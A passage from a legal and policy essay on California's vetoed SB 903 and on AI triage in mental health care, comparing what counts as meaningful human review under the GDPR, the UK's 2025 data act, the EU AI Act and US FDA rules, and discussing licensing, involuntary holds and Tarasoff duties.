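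The exception for questionnaires lets AI administer, score and pass on a standard instrument, but only if it doesn't use the answers or the score to "assess, evaluate, advise, inform, or make any decision" about the person's condition or the urgency of their need. Read literally, this lets the software send the clinician a total of 8, which looks reassuring, but bars it from marking the ninth answer in red without approval, because the mark would inform a decision about urgency. A clinic could reply that the clinician who sees the mark is already reviewing it, but that doesn't help much when no one is at the screen, such as at ten on a Friday night.

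The exception is also hard to apply to an instrument whose score is a level of risk. Software can sort the answers to the Columbia screener into low, moderate and high risk by a fixed rule, so following the "standardized scoring rules" produces the judgment that the proviso forbids. A cautious clinic would have had the software send the six answers to a clinician, who would then rate the risk.

More troubling, SB 903 set no deadline for the clinician. It would have stopped software from deciding that Marian could wait. But if the software had only scored her questionnaire and passed it on, the clinic would have complied with the triage clause even if nobody opened the result until Monday.

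The exception for advice has a similar gap. AI could recommend a licensed professional "in response to an individual's articulated expression of serious mental health concerns". Marian's first message expressed no such concerns. Software that inferred the danger from her remark about her sister would have been detecting a mental state, which the exception doesn't address. The exception also doesn't mention 988, where the person who answers may be unlicensed. California's SB 243 already requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, so a court would probably have interpreted the bill to let a chatbot show the number. But the drafters could have avoided the problem by naming crisis lines in the exception.

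### Four amendments

The Legislature's summary of the January version, which CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, describes a bill much closer to the Illinois Act, with civil penalties that a state department would impose. The summary doesn't mention triage.

The bill first covered triage on 7 April. The California Legislature's *SB 903*, an analysis from the Senate stage, already contains the definition that remained in the final version. According to the summary of the April version, a provider could use AI to triage or screen someone only after telling the patient and getting their consent. The summary treats triage mainly as something patients should know about.

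The version of 8 June was the strictest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists assessing symptoms to determine urgency among the things AI could not do. AI could draft a treatment plan if a professional approved it, but it could not rate urgency even with approval. However, the June version exempted any tool that the Food and Drug Administration or a similar federal agency had cleared, as long as the provider used it for its approved purpose.

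At that hearing Padilla agreed to add the words "without review and approval by a licensed professional" before the whole list, and the text changed on 2 July. The amended bill would have let AI perform triage if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. The same amendments deleted the broad federal exemption, which the committee thought made the narrower exemption, for chatbots that talk to patients, redundant.

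The exceptions for advice, questionnaires and ordinary scheduling seem to have been added in the last amendment, on 21 August. The committee does not mention them when it describes the June text or the July amendments, and LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records only the August amendment after those. A protection for employees was probably added in August too. Under the final text, a board could not discipline a clinician for a violation caused solely by a software feature outside her control if her employer required her to use the software. The employer was responsible for deploying the software lawfully.

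The wording of the consent rule became narrower as the bill progressed. The official summary of the final version still describes consent to AI triage, and the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reported it that way in August. But the operative clause requires consent to "record or transcribe" triage. If Marian typed her answers into a form and the software added them up, probably no one would have had to ask her permission.

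Between June and August, the bill changed from banning AI triage to requiring clinician approval, and then added an exception for routine scoring. These changes were substantial concessions to the bill's opponents.

### The case for the bill

The state associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored the bill with the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW). The psychologists and family therapists wrote to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that AI tools lack the training, clinical judgment and ethical accountability of clinicians. They added that the tools "cannot reliably identify or respond to crises" or notice subtle cues that experienced clinicians can detect.

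Whether that last claim supports the bill depends on what happens without the software. An experienced clinician on the phone with Marian may well hear something a program would miss, but that skill doesn't help her if the alternative to the software is an inbox that nobody opens before Monday. The accountability argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it would hold even for a tool that performed well. Unlike a program, a psychologist answers to a board that can take away her licence if she approves a bad rating.

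Padilla's press release *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* (EIN Presswire) cites a survey in which 80% of American Psychiatric Association members said they were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. Padilla's office presents this as a reason for the bill, but it is also a reason to worry about the bill's main safeguard, which would have relied on those professionals to approve the software's ratings.

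The Los Angeles Times reports that Padilla and his supporters also wanted to protect licensed professionals from losing their jobs to AI. That motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it may help explain why the bill required approval from someone in a listed mental health profession, even though an emergency physician or an experienced crisis counsellor might have caught the same mistakes.

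The Osteopathic Medical Board of California supported the bill alongside its sponsors, as did the association of county behavioural health directors, whose members run public services that would have had to follow the rule. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and social workers, took the position "support if amended" on the July version, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

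### The clinician bottleneck

TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected to the bill. Its executive director for California, Robert Boykin, told the Los Angeles Times that the bill would create a "clinician bottleneck" by holding up software that gets patients through intake and screening sooner. He said every county in the state was short of behavioural health workers. Padilla's side did not dispute the shortage, and Padilla said in his press release that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers for the population.

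In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the hospital and medical associations argued that the bill was largely redundant because existing licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI. They also argued that it would restrict "AI screening and scheduling tools" that support a provider's judgment without replacing it. Teladoc Health and TimelyCare, which sell remote care, also opposed the bill unless it was amended.

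The redundancy argument is fair for a chatbot that calls itself a therapist but weak for triage, because licensing law doesn't settle whether sorting an inbox is licensed work. If the law already reserved that work for clinicians, the associations would have had no screening tools to defend. Part of their complaint was also out of date by the time legislators voted, because the final text let software score a questionnaire and book an appointment without approval. The letter addressed the June version, which banned AI triage outright, and TechNet's statement appeared twelve days before the August amendment.

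A bottleneck remained, though, and TechNet was right that it would be a drawback. A clinician would have had to approve every rating before the software could act on it, including the many low ratings that turn out to be correct. Such software mainly saves a clinic the time its staff would have spent on those low ratings. The disagreement is therefore about whether a clinic may save that time when some of the people rated low are in Marian's position and nobody can tell which ones without checking.

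The bill can also be criticised on safety grounds, because it treated all triage alike, whether the software made a case more urgent or less. Software would have needed approval to book Marian a call that same night, just as it would to put her off until Tuesday, so the call would have had to wait if nobody was available to approve it. Wrongly delaying her is the more dangerous mistake, because she could die, whereas an unnecessary call only wastes an appointment. A rule modelled on Colorado's insurance bill would require approval only before software delayed someone, lowered their rating or closed their case, so software could still make a case more urgent without waiting for approval.

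### Kaiser and the existing rule on triage

NUHW had a particular employer in mind: Kaiser Permanente, a large health system and insurer. In 2026 the union filed a complaint against Kaiser with state regulators over what the Los Angeles Times describes as its alleged use of an automated algorithm in mental health triage. The dispute concerns an "e-visit", in which a patient answers questions online. Kaiser denies that it uses AI to make clinical decisions.

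Both statements could be true. SB 903 defined AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and a questionnaire that adds up points and sends everyone below ten to a routine appointment may not meet that definition. It would still be an automated algorithm, and it could make a suicidal patient wait. If an e-visit works like this, SB 903 might not have covered it, and the union would need a rule that covers triage in general.

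California has such a rule for health plans. Its timely-access law requires plans to provide telephone triage 24 hours a day, with a wait of no more than 30 minutes. It defines triage as an assessment through communication with a physician, a registered nurse or another qualified health professional trained in triage. Unlicensed staff may ask questions on behalf of a licensed colleague, but they may not use the answers to evaluate a person's condition or decide when the person needs to be seen. SB 903's exception for questionnaires would have put almost the same limit on software.

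The idea that someone may collect a patient's answers but not act on them is not new in California, and it doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine collects them. A health plan that let software alone perform the triage this law requires would have trouble showing that a qualified person had assessed the patient. The plan could respond that its online questionnaire is only a way to book care and that members can still phone a nurse. The law is clearer about the phone line than about a patient who fills in a form, gets an appointment in two weeks and never learns that she could have called.

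The timely-access law also sets a deadline, which SB 903 did not. But it binds health plans, so a clinic has no such duty to its uninsured patients, nor does a therapist to patients who pay for themselves.

### The veto

According to LegiScan, the Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 40 to 0 the next day. Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, quoted in National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*, he objected that the bill would "limit a clinician's use of tools", including by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive ...". Holland & Knight report that he complained more broadly in the same message that the bill's definitions and scope would harm legitimate clinical tools not meant to replace psychotherapy.

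Newsom objected to requiring approval for routine screening, even though the final text let AI administer and score a standard questionnaire without it. The word "determinations" probably explains why. AI could add up Marian's answers without approval, but it needed approval to conclude from the total that she could wait. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) draws the same distinction: under the bill, AI could score a questionnaire, but interpreting the result took professional judgment. On this reading, Newsom understood the exception and thought it too small.

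His view has some merit. Clinics screen many people who don't need urgent care, and a psychologist who must confirm each of their results has less time for the patients who do. The bill also covered much more than crises. It would have required the same approval for a mild score on an anxiety questionnaire as for a suicidal patient's rating.

For suicide risk, however, a clinic can safely call a result "routine" only after someone has looked at it. Marian's ninth answer is not routine, even though her total of 8 is. A narrower bill could leave ordinary screening alone but require a person to read any response that contains a sign of suicidal thinking before software can delay or close the case. It would still miss people who give no sign that the software recognises, and Marian's first message might not have given one. But it would answer most of Newsom's objection and direct clinicians'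 time to the cases where a mistake is most dangerous.

Newsom invited further work on the subject, and Padilla intends to reintroduce the bill in the session that begins on 7 December 2026, according to National Law Review. Legislators could also override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill passed with far more support than that, but overrides are rare, according to GovBuddy. For now, AB 1979 seems to leave psychologists in solo practice without an equivalent rule about AI triage.

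### A moderator instead of a clinician

Under Assembly Bill 1988, another Californian proposal, a chatbot would have to pause if a user expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours. It could resume only after a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote. The moderator did not need a clinical licence.

AB 1988's moderator would cost less than SB 903's approval, be easier to staff at night, and cover the products that people use when no clinic is involved. But a human would become involved later. Under SB 903, a professional would have to approve the software's rating before it took effect, starting with the first contact. Under AB 1988, the chatbot would handle the first expression of crisis by itself, and the second would count only if the software recognised it. Had Marian told a chatbot on Friday that her sister would be better off without her, and said much the same on Saturday, a system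 that took both remarks for tiredness would have counted neither and called no moderator.

Pausing the chatbot could stop it from making things worse, but could also cut someone off during the only conversation they are having about their crisis. The effect would depend largely on how quickly the moderator arrived and whether the user could reach a crisis counsellor during the wait. A moderator allowed only to restart the chatbot would be a human in the loop but could do little for Marian.

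## What the law counts as a human decision

A moderator who may only restart a chatbot takes part in Marian's case without deciding anything about it. European and British data protection law restrict the decisions that software may take alone, so their rules are meant to distinguish a person who decides from one who only takes part. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the person who oversees the software, and US device law is more lenient towards software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Only the AI Act mentions emergency triage, and the laws' tests lead to different results for a crisis queue.

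### Article 22 of the GDPR

Suppose Marian's clinic is in Dublin. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union described the Article as a prohibition in principle, so the clinic can break it even if Marian never complains.

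European regulators treat a decision as "solely" automated even when an employee routinely applies a score, if the employee has no real influence on the result. Under a literal reading of "solely", a clinic could avoid the Article by involving anyone in the case. For regulators, the human must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider the relevant data. A nurse who reads Marian's message, compares it with the score and decides to phone her has therefore made the decision herself.

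The effect on Marian must also be serious enough. Waiting from Friday night until Monday changes none of her legal rights, but it could easily harm her more than the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which the GDPR gives as an example of a similarly significant effect. Most people in the queue only want an appointment and lose little by waiting, as the clinic could argue, but it bought the software because some of them may be in danger.

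Article 22 allows a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The rule is stricter for health data, which the decision may use only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and the clinic must have safeguards in place. A suicide risk score is a conclusion about Marian's mental health, so it is health data even if she wrote only about her sleep and her sister.

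That short list doesn't include the grounds on which hospitals usually handle health data, such as providing care or saving the life of someone who can't consent. A ground that allows a clinic to read and file Marian's message may therefore not allow it to let software alone decide how long she waits. For that, the clinic would need her explicit consent or a specific law. Consent is a weak basis here because someone who badly needs an appointment will agree to almost anything on the form. If Marian refuses, the clinic still needs a person to read her message.

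A national parliament could pass a law authorising automated crisis triage in the public interest, as long as the law included safeguards. However, a recital to the GDPR (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but doesn't bind) adds that such decisions should not concern a child. That would make automated triage harder to justify on a text line used mostly by teenagers.

Where an exception applies, the person normally keeps the right to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. These rights work reasonably well for a refused loan, because the applicant knows about the refusal and can usually wait for someone to reconsider it. Marian doesn't know that software has put her twenty-sixth in a queue. To use these rights, she would have to find out, object and reach a person while in the crisis that made the ranking dangerous.

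### When a score is already the decision

Marian's clinic could argue that its software only produces a number and that the nurse decides what to do with it. SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts, made a similar argument to a woman whom the Court calls OQ. A lender had turned her down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

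The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. On those facts, the CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was worried that if only the lender counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, while the lender would have that duty but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

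The ruling fits Marian's queue well, at least for the low scores. If nobody opens messages below the threshold, the score always determines the outcome.

There are two complications. First, SCHUFA was an independent company that controlled its own scoring. If a vendor only runs software on the clinic's instructions, the clinic would be responsible for both the score and its use, with no gap to close. Second, the Court didn't say how often a human must follow a score before she is drawing strongly on it. A nurse who reads every message may agree with the software 97% of the time because the software is good, so you can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether she relied on the score or reached the same conclusion independently.

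Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR that would move away from the general ban on automated decisions, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to the Article's structure. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position, but talks with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament has settled its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, the clinic in Dublin has to follow the Article as the Court interpreted it.

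### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

If the clinic were in Manchester, it would face a newer test under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated under this test if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For most kinds of personal data, an organisation may let software decide alone if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

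The change matters less for crisis triage than it sounds, because the Act keeps a restriction on significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on health data and other sensitive categories. Software may make these decisions alone only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. The consent must cover all the personal data behind the decision. If the software combined Marian's message with her old patient file, her consent to the use of only the message would not be enough.

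The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that the regulator updated on 31 March, gives the most detailed account of what a human must do. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, consider the data and factors behind it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The ICO expects this review for every decision about a person, before the decision takes effect, with a record of how the human was involved.

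Under this draft, a clinic can't claim human involvement on the grounds that a psychiatrist chose the threshold below which messages wait, because designing a system doesn't count as involvement in the decisions it later makes. Having a receptionist phone Marian, type in her answers and pass on the software's rating wouldn't be enough either, because the ICO says that entering data doesn't count. Sampling some of the low-scored messages might be a reasonable step under California's AB 1979, but it isn't sufficient in the UK, because the messages outside the sample get no human involvement.

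The ICO says that a decision can be significant if it affects access to medical treatment. It also recognises that the same kind of decision may matter greatly to some people and hardly at all to others. An organisation that can't confidently tell the two groups apart should apply the safeguards to everyone. A crisis queue is a clear example, because the clinic doesn't already know which senders are in danger and uses the software to estimate it.

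The draft is less clear about simple rules. The ICO explains that a shop accepting some payment cards and refusing others isn't making an automated decision each time, because a human made the rule and the system only applies it. A system that rates tenants as higher or lower risk does make decisions. Marian's urgency score resembles the second example. A clinic rule that a nurse calls anyone who ticks the ninth question of the PHQ-9, the one about being better off dead, would be closer to the payment card example. A rule that everyone with a total score below ten waits two weeks is harder to classify, because a human chose the number but the total is an assessment of the person's health.

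The draft guidance is still under consultation. According to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version stays available until the regulator finishes the new one, which will inform a statutory code of practice on AI. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, so it will carry more weight than the guidance. Organisations need the clarity, since ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

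Ministers could also change the test. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets them specify by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. They could require a reviewer to read the patient's own words, or declare that a quick approval is enough.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. California's AB 1979 refers to a clinician who "retains the ability" to exercise judgment, wording much closer to this test than to the one for British clinics.

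### Emergency triage in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III. The list includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priority, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This covers AI software that an ambulance service uses to sort calls or an emergency department uses to rank patients.

Marian's clinic is a harder case because its inbox is for appointments, and a vendor could say it never intended the software for emergencies. The Act classifies a system largely by the purpose its provider gives it. But a vendor that advertises that its program finds suicidal people in a clinic's inbox and gets them seen first will have trouble denying that it sells a triage system. A crisis line that can send an ambulance is closer to the list, though a lawyer might argue over whether a text conversation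 about loneliness is an emergency call.

The Act exempts some listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, but this exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes using personal data to analyse or predict someone's health or behaviour. A program that scores Marian's risk of suicide is therefore profiling her and can't be exempt, even if it only sorts messages for a nurse.

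Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence points to a different conclusion. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

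Neither Article requires a clinical licence. An experienced call handler could oversee the software at an ambulance service, and a trained counsellor could do it on a crisis line. National rules on who may practise medicine still apply, so a country can require more.

The Act also doesn't require the overseer to approve each rating before it takes effect, so one person could watch a screen of incoming calls and step in when something looks wrong. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters could have required at least one such confirmation before software makes a caller wait for an ambulance.

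These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties start, Article 22 of the GDPR protects Marian more than the AI Act does, even though Article 22 never mentions triage.

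### Software that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products, and software intended to diagnose or treat a disease is generally a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software. To qualify, the software must work with medical information and not with images or signals from a device. It must also give its recommendations to a health care professional who can independently review the basis for them, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when she makes a decision about a patient.

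A program arguably meets the last condition if it shows the nurse all of Marian's message, marks the sentence about her sister and explains why it suggests "moderate", but not if it shows only "moderate, 0.43".

*Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the FDA revised in January 2026, treats software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. The revision relaxed the agency's position elsewhere. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation when only one would be clinically appropriate. A program that tells a nurse whether to send an ambulance to a suicidal caller still looks time-critical. A program that sorts appointment requests looks less so, and its vendor will probably describe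 it that way. In Marian's case, however, the difference between the two is not obvious until someone has read her message.

The exemption also doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. If a chatbot tells Marian that she can safely wait until Tuesday, no professional reviews that recommendation before she gets it. The chatbot still isn't necessarily a device, because that depends on whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and makers of general-purpose chatbots usually say they don't. If an unlicensed crisis counsellor doesn't count as a health care professional, the exemption doesn't cover her software either, even if she fully understands its reasoning.

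If software loses the exemption, the FDA may examine it, but the agency can still authorise it to work without a clinician. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. A company that showed its crisis triage was safe and effective might in principle get the same permission, but it would still have to deal with state laws on therapy and licensed work.

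The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which only advises the agency, discussed generative AI devices for mental health on 6 November 2025. Its members treated suicidality as one of the main risks of these products, since a chatbot might miss it or respond badly, and they discussed the need to bring in a human when it appears. This safeguard has the same weakness as California's AB 1988, because the software must recognise the crisis before a human is brought in.

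### What the tests have in common

| What the human needs | GDPR, Article 22 | UK test in the ICO's draft | EU AI Act | US exemption for decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to depart from the output | Yes, as regulators read "solely" | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| Relevant competence | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Competence and training for oversight | Must be a health care professional |
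| The underlying facts | Relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | Enough to interpret the output | The basis of the recommendation |
| Enough time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Time-critical software falls outside |
| Action before effect | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, unless an exception applies | Not for each case | Not addressed |
| A recorded reason | Not stated | A record of the human's involvement | Automatic logs, but no human reasons | Not stated |

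The tests agree most that a reviewer who can't change the result isn't making the decision. Formal permission to change it may not be enough. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reproduces the ICO's statement that reviewers must be confident their employer won't penalise them for overriding the system. If a manager at Marian's clinic questions every nurse who moves a patient up the queue, the nurses will soon stop doing it, even if the written policy allows it.

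They differ much more on competence. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should understand the software, and a data analyst who knows nothing about suicide might meet that description better than a psychiatric nurse. The exemption in US law has the opposite weakness, since it assumes that any health care professional can judge a recommendation if the software explains it. To decide about Marian, a reviewer needs to know what the program tends to miss and what a remark about being a burden can mean. The AI Act's "necessary competence" is vague enough to include both, which may be an advantage.

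The reviewer must see mostly the same facts that the software used. This makes sense for a loan, where the bank's file contains most of what matters. But Marian's message is a few lines long and doesn't include the most important fact, which is whether she is thinking of killing herself. A nurse could consider everything the software considered and still not know, and none of the tests requires the nurse to ask Marian.

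The European and British texts barely mention time, which crisis services usually lack. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, states that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". For Marian, "timely" has two meanings that can conflict, because the nurse needs enough time to think and Marian needs an answer tonight. The FDA recognises this conflict but responds by examining the software more closely, which doesn't give the nurse more time.

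A written reason would help a court or a supervisor find out what happened. The ICO's record of involvement could contain only a name and a time. A sentence such as "Says sister better off without her, not sleeping, calling now" takes a few seconds to type and is hard to write without reading the message. Requiring such a sentence for every low rating would add some work, but it would give a clinic much better evidence that its nurses were deciding.

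### One click, flagged cases and a conversation

Suppose the software shows the nurse a list with a name, a rating and an "approve" button in each row. She is competent and has the authority to change any rating, but she approves sixty in ten minutes without opening the messages. Regulators in the EU and the UK would probably treat these decisions as solely automated. The ICO warned in 2019 that this can happen when reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

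The clinic would have a better argument under the AI Act, since the nurse has the training and a working override. A regulator would have to argue that oversight at this speed isn't effective. US device law doesn't cover the nurse's conduct, but the vendor's marketing would matter. If the vendor had sold the product on the promise that one nurse can clear sixty patients in ten minutes, it could hardly claim to intend that she review the basis of each rating.

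A single click meets the ICO's criteria if the nurse has first opened Marian's message, read it and thought about it. The approval log alone wouldn't show whether she had. State laws that require "review and approval" leave much the same uncertainty. The clinic would also need records of whether nurses opened the message, how long they spent on it and how often they changed a rating. Even those records would show only that a nurse had the chance to notice a mistake. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers in fact catch errors.

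Suppose the nurse reviews only flagged messages, and reviews them well. She decides for the people who sent them, but the arrangement fails the ICO's draft test for everyone below the threshold, including Marian, and closely resembles the facts in SCHUFA. The AI Act might allow it if someone oversees the system as a whole. US device law presumes that a professional receives a recommendation and can review it, which is hard to apply to a message the software never flags.

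Marian is waiting because the clinic's system evaluated her. It assesses every sender and separates those who will get a call tonight from those who won't. Before the clinic bought the software, she would have waited only because of when she wrote. This change weakens the clinic's best defence, which is that leaving a message in an inbox isn't a decision because messages waited there before the software and no one called that automated.

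A clinic could fix most of this by having the nurse read every message before her shift ends, in the order the software suggests. She would then make the decision about each sender, and the software alone would determine only a delay of a few hours. For most people, that delay is too short to count as a significant effect. It might count as one for Marian, who could be in danger within those hours, so the clinic would still want a short limit on how long any message can go unread.

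In the last case, the nurse phones Marian before settling on a rating. She asks about suicide, hears how Marian answers and chooses a response. She can learn information the software didn't have, and she decides before anything takes effect. If she can also override the software's rating, this satisfies the European and British tests, whether that rating turns out to be right or wrong.

However, a conversation alone is not enough. If the clinic requires her to read questions from a screen and accept the resulting rating, she is only entering data, and the software still decides. The conversation also doesn't help if the rating had already determined that Marian would get her call on Monday.

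The person placing the call could also be a trained crisis counsellor without a licence. Her decision would count as human under the GDPR, the UK test and the AI Act if she had the same facts and authority, had enough time, and understood the software's limits. Illinois and Colorado law would not let her place the call if it counted as therapy.

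## Why proposals ask for a licence and not just a human

By European standards, a decision counts as human if a trained counsellor phones Marian, listens to her and can overrule the software. SB 903 would still have required a psychologist, a therapist or someone else on its list to approve the software's rating. Supporters of a licence requirement can argue that triage sometimes ends in a loss of liberty, that clinicians have legal duties other people don't, and that a licence is evidence of competence and can be revoked by a board. These arguments all apply to some triage decisions, but they apply much less to sorting an inbox.

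### Who may detain a person in crisis

Suppose the nurse reaches Marian, who says she intends to kill herself tonight and refuses all help. In California, certain people could then take her into custody for up to 72 hours. State of California's *Welfare and Institutions Code Section 5150* (2025) allows this if, because of a mental health disorder, a person is a danger to herself or others or is "gravely disabled", which roughly means unable to meet her own basic needs. The power belongs to:

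- peace officers
- the professional in charge of a facility that the county has designated for evaluation and treatment
- attending staff at such a facility
- designated members of a mobile crisis team
- other professionals whom the county designates

Software isn't on the list, so no program can place Marian on a hold, however accurate it is. But a police officer can, even without a clinical licence.

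Section 5150 requires probable cause to start a hold, which isn't a clinical test either. In *People v. Triplett*, a 1983 decision quoted by the police-training site The Briefing Room, a California appeal court said the officer must know facts that would lead "a person of ordinary care and prudence" to believe or strongly suspect that the criteria are met. A bare risk score would be poor evidence under this test, because it gives the officer a conclusion without facts. Marian's own words would be much better evidence, even if software had found them. *Triplett* therefore supports having a person consider the facts, but that person can be a layperson.

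A court can also order an evaluation. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the judge must find that the person is dangerous or gravely disabled and has refused or failed to accept an evaluation voluntarily. Anyone who seeks such an order knowing that the person is neither dangerous nor gravely disabled commits a misdemeanour. The state couldn't prosecute a program for doing the same.

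The law requires more clinical involvement as the confinement gets longer. Before a facility admits Marian, the professional in charge or a designee must assess her face to face. The facility can keep her for up to 14 more days only if two professionals sign a certification, and she is entitled to a review.

The leading constitutional case, *Addington v. Texas* (1979), concerned how strong the evidence must be before a court can commit someone indefinitely to a state mental hospital. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him. In most civil cases, a party wins if its claim is more likely than not to be true. The US Supreme Court decided that this standard did not protect liberty enough. It also rejected the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric judgements are rarely that certain. It held that due process, the Constitution's guarantee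 of fair procedure before the state takes away a person's liberty, requires at least clear and convincing evidence. The Court expected psychiatrists and psychologists to interpret that evidence.

*Addington* supports requiring experts when a court considers long-term commitment, but it doesn't settle who must answer a crisis message or who may start a 72-hour hold. California lets police officers start these holds, which it couldn't do if *Addington* required a clinician at that stage.

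California recently expanded the list of professionals who may be designated to start involuntary holds. GovBuddy's *AB 416* (2025) records that the governor approved a bill on involuntary commitment in October 2025. The bill requires counties to include emergency physicians on that list and protects these physicians from liability, according to a summary by BillTrack50. An emergency physician in California could therefore be authorized to detain Marian for three days, but SB 903 would not have let the same physician approve a program's assessment that Marian was at moderate risk.

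Most crisis services can't detain anyone, but they can ask the police to go to someone who hasn't agreed to it, and the officer who arrives can start a hold. On the 988 line, counsellors without a licence already make this request as a last resort. The liberty argument is a strong reason to have coercion decided by a human who knows the facts and has to answer for the decision, but it doesn't show that this person needs a clinical licence.

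### Duties that come with the profession

A clinician who takes Marian on as a patient must give her the care that a reasonably careful member of the same profession would give. If the clinician falls short of this standard of care and Marian is harmed as a result, Marian or her family can sue for malpractice. Other clinicians then testify about what a careful colleague would have done.

Triage software has no comparable profession behind it. A court can consider whether the clinic used the program carelessly or the vendor built it carelessly. But nobody trained and supervised the program as they would a colleague, so nobody can testify about how a careful program would have handled Marian's message.

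Clinicians can also have a duty to protect other people from their patients, which comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The campus police held him briefly and let him go, nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. California later narrowed the duty by statute. It now applies when a patient has told the therapist of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet it by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and the police. The rules differ between states.

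AI triage makes it unclear when a patient has communicated something to a therapist. Suppose Marian were still a patient and had written that she was going to hurt her sister, but the software scored the message as low-risk and nobody opened it. The therapist could say that Marian had told a program, not the therapist. The sister's lawyer would answer that a clinic that invites patients to write can't avoid the duty by leaving their messages unread. A court would have to decide, but a clinic that has someone read every message avoids the problem.

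*Tarasoff* is less relevant to suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court declined to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to a psychiatrist whose patient was a danger only to herself. If Marian threatens nobody else, her therapist's responsibility depends mainly on the ordinary standard of care.

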